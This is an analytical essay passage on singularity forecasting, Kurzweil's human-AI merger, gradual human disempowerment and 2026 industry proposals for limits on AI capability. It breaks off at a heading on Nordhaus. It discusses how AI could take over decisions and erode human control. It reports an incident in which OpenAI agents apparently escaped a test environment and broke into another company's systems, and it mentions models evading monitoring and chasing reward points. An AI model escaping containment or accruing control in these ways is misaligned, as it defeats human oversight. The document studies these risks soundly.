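If a quantity x grows exponentially, dx/dt = g·x, where g is the constant growth rate. After t years, x = x₀·e^(gt), where x₀ is the starting amount. The curve never becomes infinite, and it has no corner where it suddenly turns upward. On a chart that ends today, the last few years look almost vertical, but on a chart that ends ten years from now, the same years look nearly flat.

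Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium in 2006. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same kind of chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kelly also thought people living through a great transition would not notice it. He imagined cavemen around a fire, one of whom tries to persuade the others that they have started to talk.

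In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that a doubling matters more at some sizes than at others. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million, and the effects were far greater.

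Kurzweil's reply is correct, but it means the date has to come from something other than the curve. A forecaster must say what happens when the curve reaches a certain level, and why. Kurzweil has a good answer for 2029, when he expects machines to match people, but a poor one for 2045, because he chose the billionfold level himself.

### Growth that does become infinite

Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity, does become infinite in a finite time. It follows the equation dx/dt = k·x^(1+a), where k and a are positive constants. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, k·x^a. If x starts at x₀ and the growth rate starts at g, the solution is x = x₀/(1 − a·g·t)^(1/a). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(a·g), when x becomes infinite.

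If x is growing at 2% a year now, this takes 50 years for a = 1 and 100 years for a = 0.5. The table gives x as a multiple of its size today.

| Years from now | a = 0 (exponential) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 50 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 100 | no value |

After twenty-five years the three curves are still so close that measurement errors could easily hide the difference. Yet one becomes infinite after another twenty-five years, one after another seventy-five, and the third never does. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for any particular date.

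No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the date. The result still shows that feedback which looks mild today could bring enormous growth within a lifetime if it lasted. It doesn't show what will make the formula fail, how large x will be by then, or whether more of x would be good for anyone.

Two dates of this kind have already passed. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve with *a* close to 1 to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth had been speeding up for centuries, but within about a decade after that it began to slow, largely because families were having fewer children.

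For AI, a > 0 corresponds to returns to research, r, above 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes mixed evidence from 2026. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, and concluded that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Both could be true, since AI might speed up research for a while even as the research gets harder.

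### Quiggin's knife-edge

Even if computing power keeps growing as Kurzweil expects, the rest of life may not change at the same speed. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that technical progress outside computing and communications had slowed to a crawl. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to travel from the United States to Australia, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. One reader replied that publishing contracts had caused the delay, since the publisher could have sent the text over the internet. The correction is fair, but it also shows that something other than technology can set the pace of change.

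Quiggin thought the result would depend on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is exactly 1, spending on computing stays the same as the price falls. If it is higher, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and if it is lower, the share shrinks. For example, if computing takes 5% of all spending and its price halves every two years, its share after twenty years would be 20% with an elasticity of 1.2 and about 1% with an elasticity of 0.8.

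In the first case, more and more of the economy speeds up to the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. In the second case, people get computing almost free but use it for much the same things as before, and the rest of the economy keeps growing slowly. Steady growth of around 3% requires an elasticity very close to 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin judged that the elasticity was slightly above 1. He considered the singularity science fiction for the time being, but he did not rule out extremely fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

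Quiggin reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), joking in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, who has kept to 2045 since it was forty years away. Six weeks later, Quiggin posted the review again as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). In a new introduction, he wrote that if superintelligent agents became a reality, they would grow fast enough to take over the economy. Otherwise, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work largely unaffected, and investors might lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome a little more plausible but thought nobody could tell for sure.

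His framework is useful because it distinguishes faster computers from faster economic growth. Its weakness is that it relies on past elasticities, which come from machines that needed people to use them. An AI that could do a whole job without supervision would compete with workers as well as with older software, so demand for it might rise much more steeply.

### What Kurzweil has kept and changed

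In his 2024 book, Kurzweil kept both dates and wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but he changed what the word means. On a question-and-answer page about *The Singularity Is Near*, he had called the merger of people and technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come later, when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In the 2024 book, the merger itself is the singularity. This moves him from the threshold reading towards the goal reading, although he still says that nobody can be confident what life will be like afterwards.

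The scale of Kurzweil's prediction has also shrunk. In 2005 he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, or the equivalent of a billion brains for each person. In his 2024 book, he predicts that our minds will be extended "many millions-fold" by the same year.

On human-level AI, Kurzweil has been more accurate than most of his critics expected. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Kurzweil told a conference in April 2026 that human-level AI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, though he admitted that its definition can be vague (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*, in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun). The definition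 matters because its meanings range from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of life (Lindsay, 2025, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about the Turing test will be easier to judge because the two men agreed on rules.

Kurzweil was wrong about how such AI would be developed. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he expected scientists to work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years and build them into computers. They haven't, and developers reached today's AI mainly by training large networks on human writing. His timing was still roughly right, which may mean that computing power was the main obstacle or that he was lucky, and one success isn't enough to tell which.

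His forecasts about the body have done much worse. In 1999 he predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. In 2016 he said that from 2029, medicine would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By April 2026 he had moved the date to 2032.

Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate in 2010, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower. A single percentage combines forecasts about computers with forecasts about biology, and the merger requires both kinds to come true.

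### Becoming the superintelligence

Kurzweil answers the fear that machines will make people irrelevant by arguing that people will become the superintelligence. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny devices will connect the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud. People would then think with both their neurons and machines, and he says they would hardly notice which thoughts came from where. AI would be "an extension of ourselves" and no longer a competitor. The idea resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification, and Sam Altman took it up in his 2017 essay "The Merge".

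The technology is at an early stage. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company developing a nanoparticle brain interface that would be delivered through the nose, without surgery. His decision to join suggests that he believes in the approach, but it isn't evidence that the interface will work.

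Kurzweil also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a brain interface. In *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he told Fortune that people created AI, so it is already "a way of us expanding who we are", and that humans are defined by expanding how they think. But if anything that extends human thought counts as human, then Moravec's robots would be human too, even after they had taken the Earth and no people were left. The question of whether people will still matter is about particular people, whose survival doesn't depend on how we define "human".

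### Whether the person survives

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern that lasts while the atoms in the body are replaced, a view he calls patternism. If this view is correct, a computer that carried someone's pattern would carry that person.

Stephen Bryant, a commenter on Quiggin's 2005 review, objected that "Uploading is copying". If a machine scanned a woman's brain without harming it and ran the copy, she would still be sitting in the chair. However well the copy was doing, she would have no reason to let anyone kill her. Kurzweil Technologies' *Ray Kurzweil Unveils RAI* (2026) announced a "digital twin" built from Kurzweil's knowledge and reasoning, which he was to present in Geneva that July. RAI is far from an upload, but even a perfect copy could have appeared on stage beside him, and nobody would have thought he had moved into it.

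Gradual change avoids this problem. Kurzweil expects most people to add artificial parts over many years, so there would never be a second person in the chair. Moravec's example of replacing neurons one at a time somewhat supports the idea that she would survive. But each new part in that example does exactly what the old one did, while the merger is meant to make the mind vastly different. If a person is a pattern, a faithful copy has a better claim to be her than a mind a thousand times larger, so patternism supports uploading better than it supports enhancement.

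The philosopher Susan Schneider, also quoted by Fortune, warns, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." Kurzweil could reply that each stage would grow out of the last, as one might also answer Vinge's worry about minds that keep growing. But asking the changed mind wouldn't show whether the original person had survived, because it would remember its life before the changes and say that everything was fine in either case.

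### Whether the brain would still contribute

If the person does survive, Kurzweil's figures imply that her brain will supply less than a tenth of one percent of her mind's capacity, because the nonbiological part will have thousands of times the brain's capacity when the two are connected. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts that by the end of the century the nonbiological part will be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. Kurzweil also puts the brain's speed at several hundred cycles a second, compared with several billion for digital machines. A merged mind would therefore either lose most of its speed waiting for its neurons or do most of its thinking without them.

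The hypothalamus weighs only a few grams, but it helps to make us hungry, thirsty and tired, and much of what the rest of the brain does is respond to those feelings. Even if the biological brain were only a small part of a merged mind, it might likewise supply the wishes while the machine worked out how to satisfy them, so people would keep control while doing hardly any of the thinking.

For the merger to work, the larger, artificial part of the mind must faithfully serve the smaller, biological part. This is the problem of making AI do what people want, with the added danger that this AI could directly change what they want. Kurzweil gave some reason to worry in a 2024 NZ Herald profile, when he said that we can't anticipate something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain, which is hard to reconcile with calling it an extension of ourselves.

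The brain might also become a burden. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil cites Moravec's view that biology will never match what engineers can build once they understand how life works. If so, an AI attached to a person would be no more capable than the same AI alone, and somewhat slower if it had to consult her. Employers and armies would then have reason to prefer the AI alone, and merged people could lose their economic relevance even if they enjoyed their new abilities.

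### People who cannot or will not merge

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes Kurzweil asking whether there is a point at which people cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answering, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." The singularity would therefore end at least the intellectual relevance of people who remain unenhanced.

Some people would be too poor to take part. One reply, based on the law of accelerating returns, is that prices would fall. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, computing that costs a million dollars would cost a thousand after about thirteen years. Surgery and medical care have not become cheaper nearly that fast, though Kurzweil hopes to avoid surgery. A delay would also matter more than it does with a telephone, because in the same passage Kurzweil imagines enhanced scientists for whom one year is like a millennium. Even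 a year's delay would then leave latecomers a thousand years behind the rich, who could use that time to write the rules for everyone else.

Others would refuse for religious reasons, or because Schneider had convinced them that enhancement would kill them. They might not lose anything they valued if the enhanced left them alone. But if jobs and public decisions all required an enhanced mind, those who refused would lose most of their influence, and those who accepted under that pressure would hardly have chosen freely.

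Merging could also leave people with less control. Kurzweil describes the additions as virtual neurons in the cloud, which would run on computers that somebody owns. A person who did nearly all her thinking on a company's machines would depend on that company more than any employee does. The company could raise the price, change the software or cut her off, and she would rely on its machines even to work out how to object.

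### The comparison with religion

Kelly compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers straight into heaven. Believers in both expect repaired bodies, great wisdom and immortality in the near future. Kurzweil seems to enjoy the comparison. Fisher and Severini report that when a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." In his 2005 book, he described the religion of his childhood as "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas".

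Kurzweil's forecast resembles millennialism, but that doesn't show it is false. The historian Frederick Baumgartner, cited in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, defines millennialism as the belief that a fundamental transformation of society is coming, after which everything will be different. Someone who foresaw the industrial revolution in 1750 would have fitted that definition and been right. Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil in the comments on Quiggin's review, arguing that a century of steady growth through five kinds of computing hardware put the burden of proof on the doubters. Another commenter answered that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. They were at least arguing about data, and Kurzweil's dates can turn out to be wrong, unlike a prophecy without a date.

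The comparison does give us a reason to look harder at forecasts that the forecaster wants to come true. Kurzweil, who is 78, wants to live indefinitely and expects death from ageing to end after 2032, when he will be 84. He may be right, but he has a strong motive to interpret the medical evidence optimistically.

### Destiny and choice

Kurzweil has called the singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini contrast this with Bostrom's more modest view that a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is possible. People must also keep choosing to build it. Even Moore's law depended on choices, since chip companies used it to set targets and spent heavily to meet them. In a heading in his 2005 book, Kurzweil asks whether the law was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

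James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). Technology companies say that human-level AI will arrive in five to twenty years, which he argues is soon enough to justify huge investments now and late enough to put off accountability. Money and researchers then go to these companies instead of to other kinds of AI, and the prediction may come true because so many people acted on it. Meanwhile, the public stops asking whether anyone should build such a thing. For O'Sullivan, the real question is "who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build and sustain". He wants workers, local communities and citizens' assemblies to have a say, and suggests requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before they release it.

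O'Sullivan's suspicion of motives is reasonable, since the companies profit from the belief. But if enough money can make the prediction come true, then the forecasters were right that superintelligence is possible, and citizens need to know that to choose well. He is less convincing when he treats superintelligence mainly as a distraction from present harms, such as the close monitoring of warehouse workers, because a government can regulate warehouses and prepare for superintelligence at the same time. These objections don't defeat his demand for a public choice, which he says doesn't depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

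Kurzweil's writing contains two replies. The first is that a good outcome is not guaranteed. His 2024 book warns that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question", and in 2005 he accepted limited moratoriums on particular technologies. The second is his chart of computing power, which rises through a world war and many recessions. The chart is good evidence that the trend does not depend on any one company or government, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop it, because no major government has tried to slow computing progress for everyone.

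Competition may make such an attempt very hard, as Vinge argued, but the merger would require more than cheaper computing. Regulators would have to approve brain devices, and millions of people would have to want them or feel unable to refuse. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, worries that many people are growing used to the push to digitise everything, including humanity.

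## 2000 onwards: losing control without a machine revolt

In autumn 1998, Kurzweil gave part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, then unpublished, to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil's forecast alarmed Joy, who described his reaction in an essay for *Wired* magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000).

### The drift into dependence

Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil had quoted from another writer. In it, the writer supposes that machines can do everything better than people, then considers two cases.

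In the first case, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the machines' decisions bring better results. This happens without a vote to hand over power or a seizure of it by the machines. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make, and people can't switch the machines off because that "would amount to suicide".

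In the second case people keep control, but only a tiny elite runs the large systems, and it no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else if it were ruthless, while a kind one would give them comfort, hobbies and treatment for any dissatisfaction. They would then be "reduced to the status of domestic animals".

Joy then learned that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage is the plainest early statement of the endpoint reading, since most people stop mattering in both cases and neither case requires hostile machines.

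The weak step in the first case is from dependence to loss of control. People lose control of something they depend on only when nobody is left who could run it differently. A year without electricity would kill a great many people, but engineers still understand the grid and governments still decide who runs it.

Joy took the passage to his friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines, and Moravec had told Platt much the same. This reply does not answer Kaczynski's argument, even though people do get used to most things, often rightly. The drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski describes is also gradual, and the people he compares to domestic animals would be used to their lives.

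Joy quoted a better reply from Moravec. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would push the price of land and energy beyond what people could pay. The tax he proposed on automated companies could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while". People would then be safe for as long as governments wanted to look after citizens they no longer needed.

### Why institutions serve people

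Whether governments would go on wanting to is the central question of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to a loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI, without any revolt or takeover. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do this partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
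3. If AI does the work and the thinking, the second reason disappears and the first gets weaker.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Each system affects the others, so people who lose influence in one can lose it in the rest.
6. Conclusion: people could permanently lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps even the means to stay alive.

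The second step is easiest to see in an army. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse or have relatives in the crowd. Automated forces would remove that worry. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. But if AIs can write and spread an ideology, it can survive without healthy followers.

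People can lose control to AI even when everyone acts sensibly. A company that checks every decision by hand falls behind one that trusts its AI. Students decide against seven years of training for a job that AI will probably do, which leaves fewer experts and makes the AI more necessary. A benefits office automates its decisions because the machine is faster and cannot be bribed.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food and land in an economy that looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

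How plausible this argument is depends on how much of people's good treatment comes from being needed. The examples of slaves and pensioners suggest that much of it does not. Votes and family affection also protect people, so the argument requires these to fail too, which the fifth step is meant to show.

### A treasury that no longer needs workers

Imagine a country whose government collects 250 billion a year, 200 billion of it from taxes on wages. Over fifteen years, companies replace most of their staff with AI. Revenue rises to 400 billion, but only 20 billion comes from wage taxes and the rest from AI companies. The government sends everyone a generous monthly payment. Nearly everybody is better off, and a majority supported every step.

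A month-long general strike would once have cost the treasury about 17 billion, or 7% of its revenue, but would now cost less than 2 billion, or under half a percent. An education programme that costs 8 billion a year and raises wages by 5% used to pay for itself by bringing in 10 billion in extra tax. It now brings in 1 billion, so a finance minister looking for savings will see it as a possible cut.

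Then the AI companies ask for farmland to build a power station, and the residents object. The ministers know that these companies supply 95% of the government's revenue. The companies can afford lobbyists and own the AI assistants that most voters rely on for news. Their economic power has weakened the residents' influence on politics and culture. The residents live on a payment that was meant to protect them, but the government could now put pressure on them by threatening to reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, where using the state to repair the economy makes people depend even more on the state.

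Their evidence is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people. Such states can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Several oil-rich autocracies were already autocracies before they found oil, though, so the money may not have made them autocratic. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, but it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to work. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so evidence from oil can only suggest what such a state would do.

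The citizens in the example can also still vote, and a party that promised a larger payment would be popular. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes forming AI agents into companies, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Voting protects people as long as it affects what the government does, but Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue while AI systems advise the politicians, write the laws and carry them out.

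### Whether everyone would lose

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts much of this for ordinary people but not for everyone. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that somebody will own the data centres. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. This would produce extreme inequality, but a few people would still be in charge. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control, provided their AI does what they want. They would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. He guesses that all of humanity losing power in this way is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

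This is Kaczynski's second case. It would be little comfort to a shop assistant, but which case is right matters because the remedies differ. If the danger is a small group of owners, the remedies are to spread ownership and limit what any one group can do. Restricting AI itself might even help the owners if only they were allowed to use it.

Ownership may protect owners less than Davidson supposes. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example shows that the old rich can lose power to the new rich, who might again be human.

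Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* responds to the hope that well-behaved AI will solve the problem. He asks whose AI it would be. The more capable a system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government built it, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those institutions want. He also complains that people answer doubts about one system by appealing to another. When he says that automation will reduce people's economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute the money, and when he doubts the state, they appeal to culture and democracy. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture are all becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

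I think Davidson is right that the paper never shows how the last few owners would lose control. He tried to fill this gap with a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete and people gradually come to accept AIs spending resources on their own aims. Those who object use less AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Most users prefer an AI that plays down the danger. This scenario would require people to ignore sound warnings for many years, as smokers did under the tobacco industry's influence.

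*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also recommends leaving much of the problem until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to study it and respond with better tools. That is sensible if people will still be able to respond. In the invented country, however, strikes have already stopped working by the time people have a reason to strike.

### Whether people would let it happen

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the paper contains only feedback that makes things worse, and that the society it describes slides towards disaster without any real opposition. He expects movements and counter-movements, countries that go different ways, and sudden reversals. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Similarly,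 the belief that a singularity is near could cause an upheaval before any machine does, and Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

He is surely right that the smooth version is unlikely, but opposition may not end well for people. Two governments in a serious conflict might each hand more decisions to AI, and a government that feared unrest would have a reason to automate its police early.

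The two sides are closer than they look, because Kulveit and Jedlička both think people can resist. They differ over whether resistance will come without a special effort. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues against the idea that technology determines everything. He writes that humanity is badly coordinated but could become better at acting deliberately and then choose which technologies to develop.

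### The dispute of November 2026

Some opposition came from the companies building the technology. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later the news site Axios reported on opinions at Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's sources described a consensus among some employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will hand authority to superintelligent AI and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep control.

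Anthropic disputed the account. A spokesperson said that Amodei had consistently supported human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine that control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", but that only some of those who hold it think it good, NDTV Profit reported.

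Sam Altman had said earlier that month that a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if it means "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future". According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly rejected a gradual handover, and Altman wanted companies to guard against intentional transfers of control as well as the accidental kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

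On the day of the Axios report, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to say he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, even if autocracy did make faster and better decisions, as its supporters have always claimed. This argument, he added, "applies word for word against governance by AI".

He then called AI running the world a terrible idea. He had mixed views about AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program, which would save many lives but could also eliminate jobs. He added that people would sometimes rather do things themselves. He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like his own.

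The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as surgery. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. Leading is hard to describe as a task, though he was predicting this outcome and may not have welcomed it.

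All three companies had something to gain from the argument, and Axios reported that Anthropic's competitors privately feared a political backlash. Amodei's point about products is fair, because if people lose control by handing it over in many small steps, the companies' products matter more than their chief executives' posts.

### When the tasks add up

The distinction works well for a single task, since an AI that designs a drug does not govern anybody. But much of governing also consists of tasks. Suppose one AI drafts a health bill, a second estimates its cost, a third summarises public comments and a fourth advises the minister. Parliament then votes. Nobody has handed over the government, but if neither the minister nor the members can tell whether the bill does what they wanted, their role is close to that of the monarch who signs every law.

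Ministers already depend on civil servants and still control them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that people delegate all the time while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and any realistic means of getting it back. The number of tasks people delegate to AI is therefore a poor measure of how much control they have lost. A minister who distrusts an official can ask another expert and appoint someone new, but she could do neither if every expert consulted the same AI and nobody had learned the work.

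The minister might reach that point without deciding to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a system that can only give advice becomes an actor as its user stops questioning its advice. A test before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the harm depends on how much people trust the answers, which changes with use. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred answers and the minister checks one answer in a hundred, she will find about one mistake in every ten thousand answers and will probably decide to check less.

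Amodei makes one exception that supports this worry. He wants limits on how independently AI carries out the task of building the next generation of AI, because AI might then improve faster than people can control. Drafting laws, commanding police and auditing other AIs seem to need similar limits. He also thinks that no single body should decide which tasks to delegate, and would leave the choice to society, governments, companies and individual consumers. That seems right for cars and software, but it also means that nobody tracks how much has been delegated in total, which is what matters in a gradual loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and the role of AI in writing laws.

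### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published a proposal titled "People must remain in control of the future". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they want AI developers to agree to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

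Their reason, as Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports, is that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wanted what people want, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This goes further than the usual fear of a disobedient machine. Altman and Brockman think docility, which was all Good had asked for, is not enough, and that society, not just the companies, should decide how far AI should go.

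In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it did not know whether its rivals kept to similar standards. The pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

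OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure for a limit. It shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the correct next piece a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p. The average loss over a whole text is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely options.

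According to OpenAI figures in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model. A small change in log-perplexity can therefore accompany a very large change in what a model can do. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

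Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's figures. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that perplexity alone would not restrain dangerous AI. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which can make the model much more capable without changing that score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models, with ability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

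| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on the first stage would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase points or adopt the wrong goals.

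The table is a strong argument against relying on one number. But OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, and Pachocki had admitted that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes. Kaplan did not reject limits either. He would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, place external auditors in the companies, and make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. The two companies therefore disagreed mostly about what to measure. Neither had settled who would enforce a limit, and InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures.

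### Stopping part-way

Joy wanted people to give up some kinds of research altogether, and a series of limits is a milder idea. If people can approach the singularity in steps, they might take the first few for the medical cures and decline the rest. The singularity would then be a choice that people make several times rather than the destiny Kurzweil described, and forecasters would have to predict only as far as the next step.

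This depends on the steps being small, and OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that they are. If nobody knows what a model will be able to do between 0.70 and 0.68, then each limit is itself a small threshold. The phrase "relative to people" causes another difficulty, because the limits may rise as human abilities grow, and people with AI assistants can already do more than people without them. If those assistants count, every new model helps raise the limit on the next one.

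Declining to build superintelligence would also have to be a joint decision, since OpenAI's promise never to build it on bad terms would restrain only OpenAI. The September pause counts slightly against Vinge's view that competition makes the outcome unavoidable, because a leading company stopped for a while without a guarantee that its rivals would too. A permanent halt would mean giving up far more, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try harder to get round a restriction the more value it sacrifices.

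Limiting what AI can do would not alone prevent gradual disempowerment. The invented country could lose control of its treasury to AI no cleverer than a good civil servant, as long as it was much cheaper. People would also need to limit what they delegate, and to do so early, because it is much easier to stop handing over work than to take it back. Taking it back requires people who still know how to do it. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand although the autopilot handles most of the flight. Similarly, a government that wanted to be able to take work back would have to keep training and paying officials to do what a machine already did better.

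## 2015 onwards: whether human work would still be needed

A government that trains officials to do what a machine does better is doing so as insurance, but most people are paid because someone wants what they produce. Since 2015, economists have tried to work out whether anyone would still want what people produce after a singularity, and which published statistics would show that one was coming.

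### Nordhaus's tests

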